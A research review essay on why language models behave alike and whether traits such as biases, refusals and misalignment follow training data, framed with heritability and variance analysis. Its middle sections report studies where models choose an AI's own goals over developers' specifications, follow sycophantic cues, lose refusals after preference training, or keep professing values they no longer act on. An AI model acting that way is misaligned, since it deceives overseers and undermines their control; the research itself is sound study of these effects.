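When a task has no right answer, accuracy cannot explain why models respond alike. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave language models creative tasks. Kim and colleagues report that they found the models' responses to be much more similar to one another than people's responses are. Li and colleagues, whose team includes Wenger, cite this as a reason to study the causes of similarity, since using such models may narrow people's own ideas.

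Shared training text only partly explains why different models give similar answers. That text is varied because many people wrote it, so two models that faithfully reproduced its distribution would both give varied answers. Something else must make each model's answers less varied than its training text and lead different models to favor similar ones.

Post-training may well make models more similar. According to Kim and colleagues, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the code a model writes varies less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the sampling did not remove this effect, which was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers people rate highly. Companies that ask raters for similar qualities could therefore end up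 with models that have a similar style, even if they train on different corpora. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists post-training as one possible cause of correlated forecasts, along with shared web text and the broadly transformer-based architecture of all three models, but does not choose between them.

Distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, can also make two models similar, even if their original corpora had little in common. One diffusion model trained only on another's generated pictures came to match it on 80 per cent of noise samples. Distillation can also leave no public trace. On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions, or 22 per cent of the total, and chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues report that no public statement connects the two models. By comparison,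 a Llama model with vision and the related text-only Llama model agreed on 97 per cent of their common errors. Shared web pages are unlikely to make two separately trained models agree as closely as text-unicorn and Palmyra did. An undisclosed common origin, or a mistake in the leaderboard's records, is much more plausible.

Accuracy, company, base model and size all help predict which released models will make the same mistakes. Shared training text may explain why several of these factors are predictive, since models from one company or one base model usually have text in common, but shared weights and similar post-training may also explain it. Isolating the effect of shared text would require pairs of models that differ only in their training corpora, and a record of how much those corpora overlap. Li and colleagues came closest to this with their small language models, but they compared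 the models' internal representations and did not check whether a larger shared corpus leads to more of the same mistakes.

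## Do biases and dispositions follow the training data?

Two models that make the same mistakes on an exam may still behave differently towards a user. One might refuse a dangerous request that the other answers, or give in when the user insists on something false. The claim that such traits "follow the data" may concern any of three questions. Does changing the training data change the trait? Does the trait persist when the data stay the same but something else changes, such as the random seed or the architecture? At which stage of training does the model acquire the trait?

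Training data can affect a trait without fully determining it. Suppose that adding some text to a corpus raises a model's refusal rate from 60 to 80 per cent on average, but that two runs on the same corpus also differ by 20 points. Someone who knew the whole corpus still could not say how often a particular model refuses.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied where language models get cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists find in people. They tested for 32 biases by asking each question in two versions, one neutral and one designed to trigger the bias. In the test for anchoring, for example, the model plays a manager who decides what share of some equipment to give to a new project. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than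 74 per cent. If mentioning 74 raises the answer, the model gets a positive score. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

The study used two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Their developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The resulting models sometimes had opposite biases. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The cause can't be identified from this comparison, because the models differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

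Itzhak and colleagues therefore swapped the fine-tuning datasets. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave 12 models. If a bias comes from the fine-tuning data, the models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 should resemble each other, whichever pretrained model they started from. If it comes from pretraining, all the OLMo models should resemble each other instead. Four of the biases, averaged over the seeds, show that both things happen:

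| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing (the answer depends on the wording) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight (past events seem predictable) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Loss aversion (losses count more than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first three biases barely change when the fine-tuning data change, but they differ a good deal between OLMo and T5. Loss aversion changes a good deal with the fine-tuning data and barely differs between the two models.

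Itzhak and colleagues compared models on all 32 biases at once by measuring the distance between their lists of bias scores. The average distance was 1.18 between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and 1.33 between models fine-tuned from different ones. When they grouped the models by fine-tuning data instead, the averages were 1.24 for the same data and 1.28 for different data. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

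Pretraining has a larger effect than fine-tuning, but neither effect is large. Two models that share their pretraining are only about 11 per cent closer than two that do not, so most of the distance between any two models has some other source. The method may also have made pretraining look more important, because the researchers saved computing power by cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and using LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. As a check, they examined six models that other groups had fine-tuned in full from Llama 2 and Mistral, and these also grouped by pretrained model.

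### What a pretrained model brings with it

The swap separates the effect of the fine-tuning data from the effect of everything that came before it, which includes more than the pretraining corpus. OLMo is a transformer that learned to predict the next token. T5 learned by filling gaps in text, and its transformer has a different design, with one part that reads the whole input and another that writes the answer. The two models also differ in size, tokenizer and starting weights. Any of these differences could explain why OLMo is more sensitive to framing than T5.

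Architecture is a less likely reason for the different biases of Llama 2 and Mistral, because both are next-token transformers with about 7 billion weights and fairly similar designs. But their developers haven't published the training corpora, and the models started from different weights.

Isolating the effect of the corpus requires pretraining the same architecture on different text. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but rejected it as too expensive.

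### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or seize power. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI. They trained one model on the ordinary corpus and filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the data, for another. For two more, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and film summaries, amounting to about 1 per cent of the data. In these documents an AI faces a dilemma, and it behaves well in those given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

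The test had 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. Choosing the AI's own goals counts as misaligned. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and tested the models again. In some further models, they added the synthetic documents only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training.

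| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 15% |

Changing the training data changed the trait, sometimes greatly, and much of the change survived post-training. Before post-training, a corpus depicting well-behaved AI throughout lowered the misaligned share by 36 points compared with the ordinary corpus. After post-training, the difference was 22 points, or 29 if the prompt told the model it was an AI assistant, so roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the effect remained.

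Guessing cannot explain the scores of 9 and 74 per cent, but the 45 per cent for the ordinary corpus is harder to interpret because it is close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. A model that always picks the first option would also score 50 per cent, since each question appears with the options in both orders, and the model trained on the ordinary corpus had the strongest tendency of this kind. Its score may reflect no preference between the options as much as a learned tendency to misbehave.

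The documents also resembled the test, since Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of them for each of 2,671 of its questions. On the remaining questions, for which they wrote none, the documents about well-behaved AI still cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent, so the models had not just memorised answers. But those questions pose similar dilemmas. Stories about a kind AI in ordinary situations had much less effect, and general personality traits such as extraversion hardly changed. The models seem to have learned how an AI acts in a certain kind of dilemma rather than a general character.

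The models trained on documents about badly behaved AI suggest that the data mixture alone doesn't determine the trait. The model trained with about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents spread through training ended up less misaligned than the one trained on the ordinary corpus (27 against 35 per cent). The model given 500 million tokens of them at the end of training ended up more misaligned (46 per cent). Tice and colleagues suggest that a lot of early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. They trained each model only once, so chance might be involved, but in these results the timing of the documents mattered more than their number.

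### Which stage sets a trait

Post-training in that experiment conflicted little with what the models had already learned, because its safety examples dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language rather than with an AI that seeks power. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later data conflict with earlier data.

Researchers trained models of up to 110 billion weights on documents about a fictional shipping service. In one version, dispatchers follow a charter with rules of fairness, and in the other they maximise profit. Each model then received 8,192 examples of choosing a ship, and in all of them the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the researchers tested cases where the two conflict, the models mostly chose as the earlier documents had taught them. The charter model followed the charter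 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. These few demonstrations had outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier text. In conversation, though, the charter model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who judged its disposition by asking about it would have missed the change.

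The earlier documents also had some effect on whether models followed rules that the later examples left out. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model not trained on documents about the charter.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies of safety training which found that behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to remove with post-training. The results of Baines and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this. The researchers added their documents after pretraining, and the motives were invented and had no support elsewhere in the corpus. A habit that appears throughout trillions of tokens may be much harder to remove.

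Some traits seem to come from post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examines which side models take in geopolitical disputes and reports that this bias enters in post-training. That would make sense if the pretraining corpus contains all sides of a dispute and the people who write or rate the example answers favour one.

Other traits develop over several stages of training. For example, a model may drop a correct answer because the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced this behaviour to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look back at earlier tokens. Most pretrained models already used these heads to follow cues in plain text. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, a model also followed cues in chat format. Reinforcement learning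 then strengthened the effect in almost every comparison.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), by contrast, reports that pretrained models almost never follow such cues. Prompt format might explain the disagreement, since Gupta and colleagues found that whether a pretrained model follows cues at all depends on the format. A researcher who tested pretrained models only in a format where they don't follow cues would conclude that post-training created the habit.

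*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) finds a similar mixture. Part of the bias it measures was largely in place after pretraining and changed little later. The rest appeared mainly in fine-tuning, and as it grew, the measured total rose from 35.8 per cent after fine-tuning on examples to 46.2 per cent after training on preferences and 51.5 per cent after reinforcement learning.

### The same data in a different order

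Two models trained on exactly the same text can end up with different traits. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took copies of one partly trained model with a billion weights and continued their pretraining on two blocks of 500 million tokens. One block was filtered web text, and the other was safety text, made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Some copies got the safety text first and others got it last. All copies then had the same post-training. They were fine-tuned on examples, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then trained on preferences for helpful answers.

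The preference training made all the models refuse less, but by different amounts. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 36 points when the safety text had come first and by 21 when it had come last. The data mixture was identical, so it can't explain the difference.

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues gave each copy a single block. After fine-tuning on examples, the model with safety text and a model with web text scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The same preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 24 points in one and 32 points in the other. Models with similar test scores can therefore respond differently to further training.

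The model with safety text also refused more harmless requests, so the change wasn't purely a gain in safety. The effect was 9 points when the 500 million tokens made up about 1 per cent of pretraining, but about half a point when they followed 4 trillion tokens of other text. The order of small blocks of data may therefore matter little in a fully trained commercial model, although developers often reserve much larger amounts of special data for the end of training.

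### The same data with a different seed

Random choices in training can change how a model generalises. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies had the same pretrained weights and training examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the starting weights of the small final part that gives the answer. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

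McCoy and colleagues then tested harder cases, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but do not imply each other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some copies had learned to use grammar, while others relied on something close to checking whether the two sentences share their words. Both methods work on most of the training examples, so training could lead to either one.

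BERT is small and old by now, and pretraining on far more text could make the random seed matter less. *PolyPythias* (2025) tested this by pretraining the Pythia language models again from new seeds, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. It concludes that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models give to the next token. During training, models with different seeds first become more alike, then move sharply apart, then slowly become more alike again. This last stage is faster in larger models and never happens in the smallest. The models' predictions are also more alike for common words and function words than for rare words and content words.

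Biases vary more between training seeds than exam scores do. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, three copies of OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored 45, 46 and 45 per cent on MMLU. Their scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The copies of T5 fine-tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouritism towards one's own group. Bias scores averaged over seeds partly matched those of the developers' own models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, but a buyer gets a single model, whose biases can differ from the average.

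Safety can also depend on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model several times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 on a test of harmful answers, depending on the seed.

A likely reason is that the training examples contain many facts but few situations that reveal a bias. Two models with the same loss must have learned roughly the same facts, but the loss does little to determine how either responds to an irrelevant number in a question. Some of the variation is probably measurement error, since a bias score is the difference between two answers and so contains the noise of both.

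These comparisons vary the seed, the data or its order. None of them trains two architectures on the same corpus with the same post-training, so they don't show whether a Mamba model would refuse the same requests as a transformer trained on the same text.

### The same data from a different starting point

What a model learns from a dataset can also depend on its weights when training on that dataset begins. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it generate text such as lists of numbers, removed any reference to the animal, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often acquired the preference, but not when the two models had started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with small Pythia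 models and found some transfer even then, though it was far weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 per cent of students came to favour the animal more than any student in a control group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had the same starting weights but were pretrained on the data in a different order, this happened in 47 per cent of runs, typically by 6 points. With different starting weights and a different order, it happened in 19 per cent, typically by less than 1 point. In OLMo models, sharing starting weights did not clearly increase transfer unless the teacher and student were identical.

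### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning makes "the same data" hard to define. The developer supplies prompts and a grader, which may be a program that checks answers or another model that scores them. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with high scores more likely. The model therefore learns mostly from its own text, so another model given the same prompts and grader would learn from different text.

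Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $\pi^*$ the trained model's. Suppose a model is three times as likely to flatter the user as to be frank. If the grader gives both answers the same score, the trained model will still be three times as likely to flatter. If the grader gives flattery 0.2 more and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and flattery becomes 22 times as likely. On this account, reinforcement learning preserves traits that the grader ignores and amplifies or suppresses those it notices. The Finetuner's Fallacy also cites work which found that,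 even without an explicit penalty, training on a model's own answers tends to find a solution close to the starting model.

However, the formula covers only the prompts used in training, and because every prompt shares the same weights, training can also change how a model responds to other prompts. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a penalty of this kind to teach two of their models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models reached about 59 per cent accuracy. Although the training did not reward any change in refusals, the refusal rate fell by 17 points in the model with web text and by 6 points in the model with safety text, so the size of the change depended on earlier data.

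Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could also erase most of the effect of earlier text. They repeated the shipping experiment on another model, again with cases where the charter and profit led to the same choice. The charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when the model learned by reinforcement learning and answered without reasoning first. After that reinforcement learning, the models mostly chose profit whatever they had read before. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit.

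*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports something similar for compassion towards animals, which its models had learned from documents before post-training. A model scored 30.3 per cent on a test of compassion after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, compared with 15.4 per cent after reinforcement learning on helpfulness. Models that had learned from example answers in the same two domains scored well above both. The test had only 30 questions, so the figures are uncertain.

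Traits can also enter through the grader. When the grader is itself a language model, it has its own pretraining, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that such graders carry value biases from their pretraining into the scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether a grader's dispositions, such as harshness or rudeness, pass to a model through scores alone. In one group of twelve tests, six showed a clear effect by the end of training, but in two of those six the model had moved away from the grader's disposition.

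A developer who wanted a new model to behave like an old one could reuse the corpus, the prompts and the grader and still get a different result. From the first step, the new model would learn from answers it wrote itself, so any difference left over from pretraining would affect those answers and what it learned from them.

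## Is the data mixture what models inherit?

A new model usually resembles the one it replaces, but the resemblance alone does not show its cause, because the developer may have reused the corpus, the network design, the training code, the post-training examples or even the weights. Geneticists have a similar problem with families, since parents give their children both genes and a home. Researchers can apply the geneticists' method of separating the two to models, but the same objections apply.

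### Inherited and heritable

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, a trait is heritable if it varies within a population and offspring resemble their parents in it more than they resemble random members. The heritability of the trait is the share of the variation that is due to genetic differences:

$$H^2=\frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

Here $V_P$ is the variance of the trait (the average squared distance from the population's mean), and $V_G$ is the part of that variance due to genes.

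A trait can be inherited without being heritable in this sense. Genes build human legs, but nearly everyone is born with two, and most exceptions come from accidents or illness. The heritability of the number of legs is therefore close to zero.

The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with two students, one 6 feet 2 inches tall and the other 4 feet 2. Suppose both were cloned and each clone was raised in the other student's environment. If each clone grows as tall as its original, genes explain the difference in height, and if the heights switch, the environment does. Researchers can run the equivalent experiment on neural networks by training each of two architectures on each of two corpora.

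Selection has a lasting effect only on heritable traits, those that offspring share with their parents. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) argues that evolution by natural selection requires individuals to differ, those differences to affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents' success in doing so to correlate with their offspring's. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the conditions. Lewontin adds that the mechanism of inheritance doesn't matter, so traits could pass through culture as well as genes. Language models plausibly meet these conditions, because they differ, developers build on some and abandon others, and a new model tends to share the strengths of the models it builds on.

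But a correlation between old and new models could come from a reused architecture or copied weights as easily as from reused data. For the data mixture to be the main thing models inherit, mixtures must differ between models, since a corpus that every developer used could shape all models profoundly without explaining any difference between them. The differences in mixture must also cause differences in traits. Finally, developers must pass the mixture on to new models, and it must keep its effect when they change the architecture, the size or the rest of the recipe.

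### Dividing up the variance

Suppose researchers train several architectures on several corpora, with several random seeds for each combination. They can write a model's score on some trait as a sum:

$$Y=\mu+D+A+I+\varepsilon$$

The average over all the models is $\mu$. $D$ is how far models trained on this corpus lie above or below that average, and $A$ is the same for the architecture. $I$, the interaction, is whatever is peculiar to this pairing of corpus and architecture, and $\varepsilon$ is chance, including the effect of the seed. If every corpus is paired with every architecture equally often, the variances add up too, and the share due to data is

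$$\frac{V_D}{V_D+V_A+V_I+V_\varepsilon}$$

Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, writes the same kind of equation for genes and environments.

The scores below are invented, and they leave out chance.

| Example | Corpus 1: transformer, state-space model | Corpus 2: transformer, state-space model | Data | Architecture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, very different corpora | 70, 66 | 50, 46 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
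| General knowledge, nearly equal corpora | 61, 57 | 59, 55 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Copying a long text | 90, 50 | 80, 60 | 0% | 90% | 10% |

With the very different corpora, the average score is 58. Models trained on corpus 1 average 68 and those trained on corpus 2 average 48, each 10 points from the overall average, so $V_D$ is $10^2$, or 100. The two architectures average 60 and 56, so $V_A$ is $2^2$, or 4. These two effects account for every score exactly, so there is no interaction, and the share due to data is 100/104.

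With the nearly equal corpora, the transformer still leads by 4 points, yet architecture now explains 80 per cent of the variance instead of 4 per cent. The architectures are unchanged, but the corpora are more alike, so there is less variation for data to explain.

The share explained by data can be zero even when the corpus affects every score. On the copying test, changing the corpus changes each score by 10 points, but corpus 1 is better for the transformer and worse for the state-space model, so the two effects cancel in the average.

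Random variation between seeds adds to the total variance, so it lowers every other share. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, $V_\varepsilon$ is 4, and the share due to data falls from 96 to 93 per cent when the corpora are very different and from 20 to 11 per cent when they are nearly the same. With only one run for each combination of architecture and data, we can't separate this random variation from the interaction between the two.

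Merrill and colleagues published scores for the Olmo 3 transformer and their hybrid model both before and after midtraining, so midtraining can stand in for a change of data. The shares below are calculated from those scores, but the calculation is not in their paper.

| Test | Before midtraining: transformer, hybrid | After midtraining: transformer, hybrid | Midtraining | Architecture | Interaction |
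|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3, 27.0 | 59.8, 61.2 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| General question answering | 68.5, 66.8 | 71.3, 73.6 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 31.2, 35.7 | 36.6, 43.1 | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 64.0, 67.4 | 67.3, 70.9 | 49% | 51% | 0% |

For the same four models, midtraining's share ranges from 49 to 99 per cent depending on the test. The midtraining data were rich in mathematics, which probably explains the top row. These shares somewhat overstate the effect of data, because midtraining adds more training as well as different text. Each position also has only one model, so some of the interaction may be due to chance.

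### The share describes a population

Lewontin objects to heritability mainly because people read it as a fact about the trait. If one man mixes mortar and another lays bricks, he argues, it would be absurd to measure their contributions to the wall by the volumes of mortar and bricks. Similarly, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of one model's politeness comes from its data, since a corpus has no effect without a network to train on it. Analysis of variance instead addresses why the members of a population differ, and the result depends on which members the population includes.

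The training corpus can strongly affect a model's test scores. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.4 billion weights on three corpora: C4, RedPajama and their own more carefully filtered DCLM-Baseline. For each corpus, they tried five combinations of learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and weight decay. They scored each model by its average over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. With the best settings, the models scored 23.7 on C4, 25.7 on RedPajama and 30.2 on DCLM-Baseline. A calculation from the published scores of all 15 models attributes 79 per cent of the variance to the corpus, 17 per cent to the settings, and the remaining 4 per cent to chance and the interaction between corpus and settings.

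Excluding the models trained on DCLM-Baseline reverses the result. Among the ten models trained on C4 and RedPajama, the corpus explains 32 per cent and the settings 57 per cent. Each result is correct for the set of models it covers.

An experiment's design can also determine in advance how much of the difference between models is due to data or architecture. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) compares architectures with 1.3 billion weights, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Average scores on common-sense tests range from 52.1 for an older recurrent design to 56.4 for a hybrid, with an ordinary transformer at 52.3. Data explain none of these differences because every model had the same data, just as architecture explains none of the differences in a study that trains one architecture on many corpora.

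Lewontin points out that genes may explain little of the variation in a trait either because they hardly affect it or because everyone in the population has the same ones, and that analysis of variance cannot distinguish these cases. Similarly, nearly all leading language models have been transformers for years, so architecture could not explain much of how they differ, however strongly it affects them. But Merrill and colleagues list several recent hybrids of attention and recurrence, including Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. As such designs spread, architecture could explain more of the variation in traits such as exact recall, even though each architecture works as it did before.

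Making every developer use the same corpus could make models more or less alike, depending on the corpus. In the copying example, the total variance is 250. If every developer switched to corpus 1, the scores would be 90 and 50, with a variance of 400. With corpus 2, they would be 80 and 60, with a variance of 100. Lewontin makes the same point about genes and environments, where removing one source of variation can increase the total.

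A further difficulty is that the data and architectures of released models tend to be correlated, which was also a problem in the surveys of vision models. Suppose a well-funded company has the better corpus and the better architecture, and a poorer rival has neither. In the first invented example, their models would score 70 and 46. The variance would then be 144, with 100 from data, 4 from architecture and 40 from the correlation between them. That 40, or 28 per cent of the total, cannot be attributed to either factor alone.

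### If all models converge, data explain less

The platonic representation hypothesis is in tension with the data view, though people sometimes treat it as support. If large models reach the same representation whatever their training data, then in the variance equation $D$ is the same for every corpus and $V_D$ is zero. Data can explain the differences between models if they converge only when they share data.

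Telling these possibilities apart requires changing the architecture and the corpus separately:

| | Changing the corpus makes little difference | Changing the corpus makes a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the architecture makes little difference** | The trait is nearly universal | Data explain the differences |
| **Changing the architecture makes a large difference** | Architecture explains the differences | Both matter, perhaps through their interaction |

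Many results cited for the data view compare only models trained on the same data. For example, Pythia and Mamba have nearly as many features in common as two Pythia models do, but all of them were trained on The Pile. This result doesn't show whether the shared features are universal or depend on the data. A third model trained on quite different text would have the same features if they were universal, but not if they depended on the data.

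The loss-to-loss curves for Llama and Mamba are more informative because that study varied both the corpus and the architecture. The curves changed with the corpus and barely with the architecture, so they belong in the top right. The periodic patterns in how models store numbers look universal. Training passes them on to every model, much as people inherit two legs, so they don't distinguish one model from another.

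The re-tests of the platonic hypothesis are consistent with both ideas. Nearly all models could group the world in the same broad way, while the finer structure depends on the data. The ideas conflict only if both are applied to the same trait.

### What one Olmo model passes to the next

Models inherit a data mixture only if developers reuse it. Most commercial developers do not reveal enough for others to check this, but the Allen Institute publishes nearly everything. With the first *OLMo* model (2024), it released the training code, the final weights, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, the whole Dolma corpus and tools for reconstructing the order of the training data. Another developer could copy any of these without the others.

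The institute's own later models reuse different parts:

| New model | Data | Architecture | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base, successor to OLMo 2 | New corpus, mostly from the same types of source | Transformer again | New |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, made from Olmo 3 Base | Post-training examples added | Unchanged | Copied |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, made from Olmo 3 Think | More reinforcement learning | Unchanged | Copied |
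| Olmo Hybrid, counterpart to Olmo 3 | Nearly the same | Three quarters of the layers replaced | New |

The data mixture carries over only loosely from one base model to the next. Ettinger and colleagues built new datasets for every stage of Olmo 3. They removed duplicates more thoroughly, repeated the better documents more often and added a large collection of scientific PDFs. They kept the same types of sources but changed the text and the proportions. They also kept the general training plan of *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which has separate recipes for pretraining, midtraining and post-training, in that order.

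Developers can also reuse a recipe for a model of a different size. According to VentureBeat, the institute applied the recipe it had developed for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo to Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which has 32 billion weights.

Each kind of copying preserves a different part of a model's score. An exact copy of the weights preserves everything, including the accidents of one training run. Retraining the same architecture on the same corpus with a new seed preserves $D$, $A$ and $I$ but not $\varepsilon$. Training a different architecture on the corpus preserves only $D$. Suppose data account for 60 per cent of the variance in some trait, architecture for 10, interaction for 10 and chance for 20. Among many pairs of models, the expected correlations are

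| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights | 1.0 |
| Corpus and architecture | 0.8 |
| Corpus only | 0.6 |
| Architecture only | 0.1 |

This works like a twin study. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so geneticists estimate heritability from how much more alike identical twins are. In the encyclopedia's example, heights correlate at 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, and doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.8. For models, the correlation between pairs that share only a corpus directly estimates the fraction of the variation due to data, if researchers choose the architectures independently.

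Nobody has measured such correlations for a wide range of traits, but they would surely differ. Copies of OLMo fine-tuned with different seeds, for example, matched closely on MMLU but not in their biases. Retraining such a model would recover its knowledge but perhaps not its biases, whereas copying its weights would preserve both.

### Do good corpora stay good?

If a corpus produced a trait only in one architecture or at one size, a successor trained on the same corpus could lack that trait. Developers already rely heavily on a corpus having similar effects on small and large models. They compare corpora on small models because large ones cost too much, then train the large model on the corpus that gave the best results.

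In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested that bet. They trained 1,050 transformers, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds. The corpora included C4, Dolma and FineWeb-Edu, and versions that left out code or Reddit, filtered the text more strictly or blended two corpora in different proportions. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better models at the largest size, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

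Comparing the scores of models with 150 million weights identified the right corpus in about 80 per cent of the 300 pairs. That left about 60 wrong, compared with 150 for coin flips. Some of the errors were probably near-ties, since many of the corpora are variants of one another and scores for the same corpus varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Others may be real reversals. Magnusson and colleagues saw the trends for different corpora cross frequently as models grew, though they found it hard to tell true crossings from noise.

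The best corpus was easier to predict on some tests than on others. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, results from small models were enough to predict it with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the full run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even partly trained versions of the largest models were barely informative. A test is easier to predict when scores vary widely between corpora or little between random seeds. Part of the apparent instability in the effect of data therefore comes from tests that are too noisy to detect it.

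The DataComp-LM results extend to larger models. Li, Fang and colleagues built corpora in ten ways and correlated the scores of small models trained on them with the scores of models with 6.9 billion weights. The correlation was 0.838 for models with about 400 million weights, 0.956 for 1.4 billion and 0.982 for 2.8 billion. They also trained a modified transformer and a Mamba model on several corpora, and those that did well in the original architecture also did well in these.

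This is good evidence that the average benefit of a corpus carries over, even to a state-space model, but it doesn't show that architecture has little effect. If Mamba had scored exactly 10 points lower on every corpus, the correlation would have been 1. A high correlation shows that $I$ is small compared with $D$, but it doesn't measure $A$.

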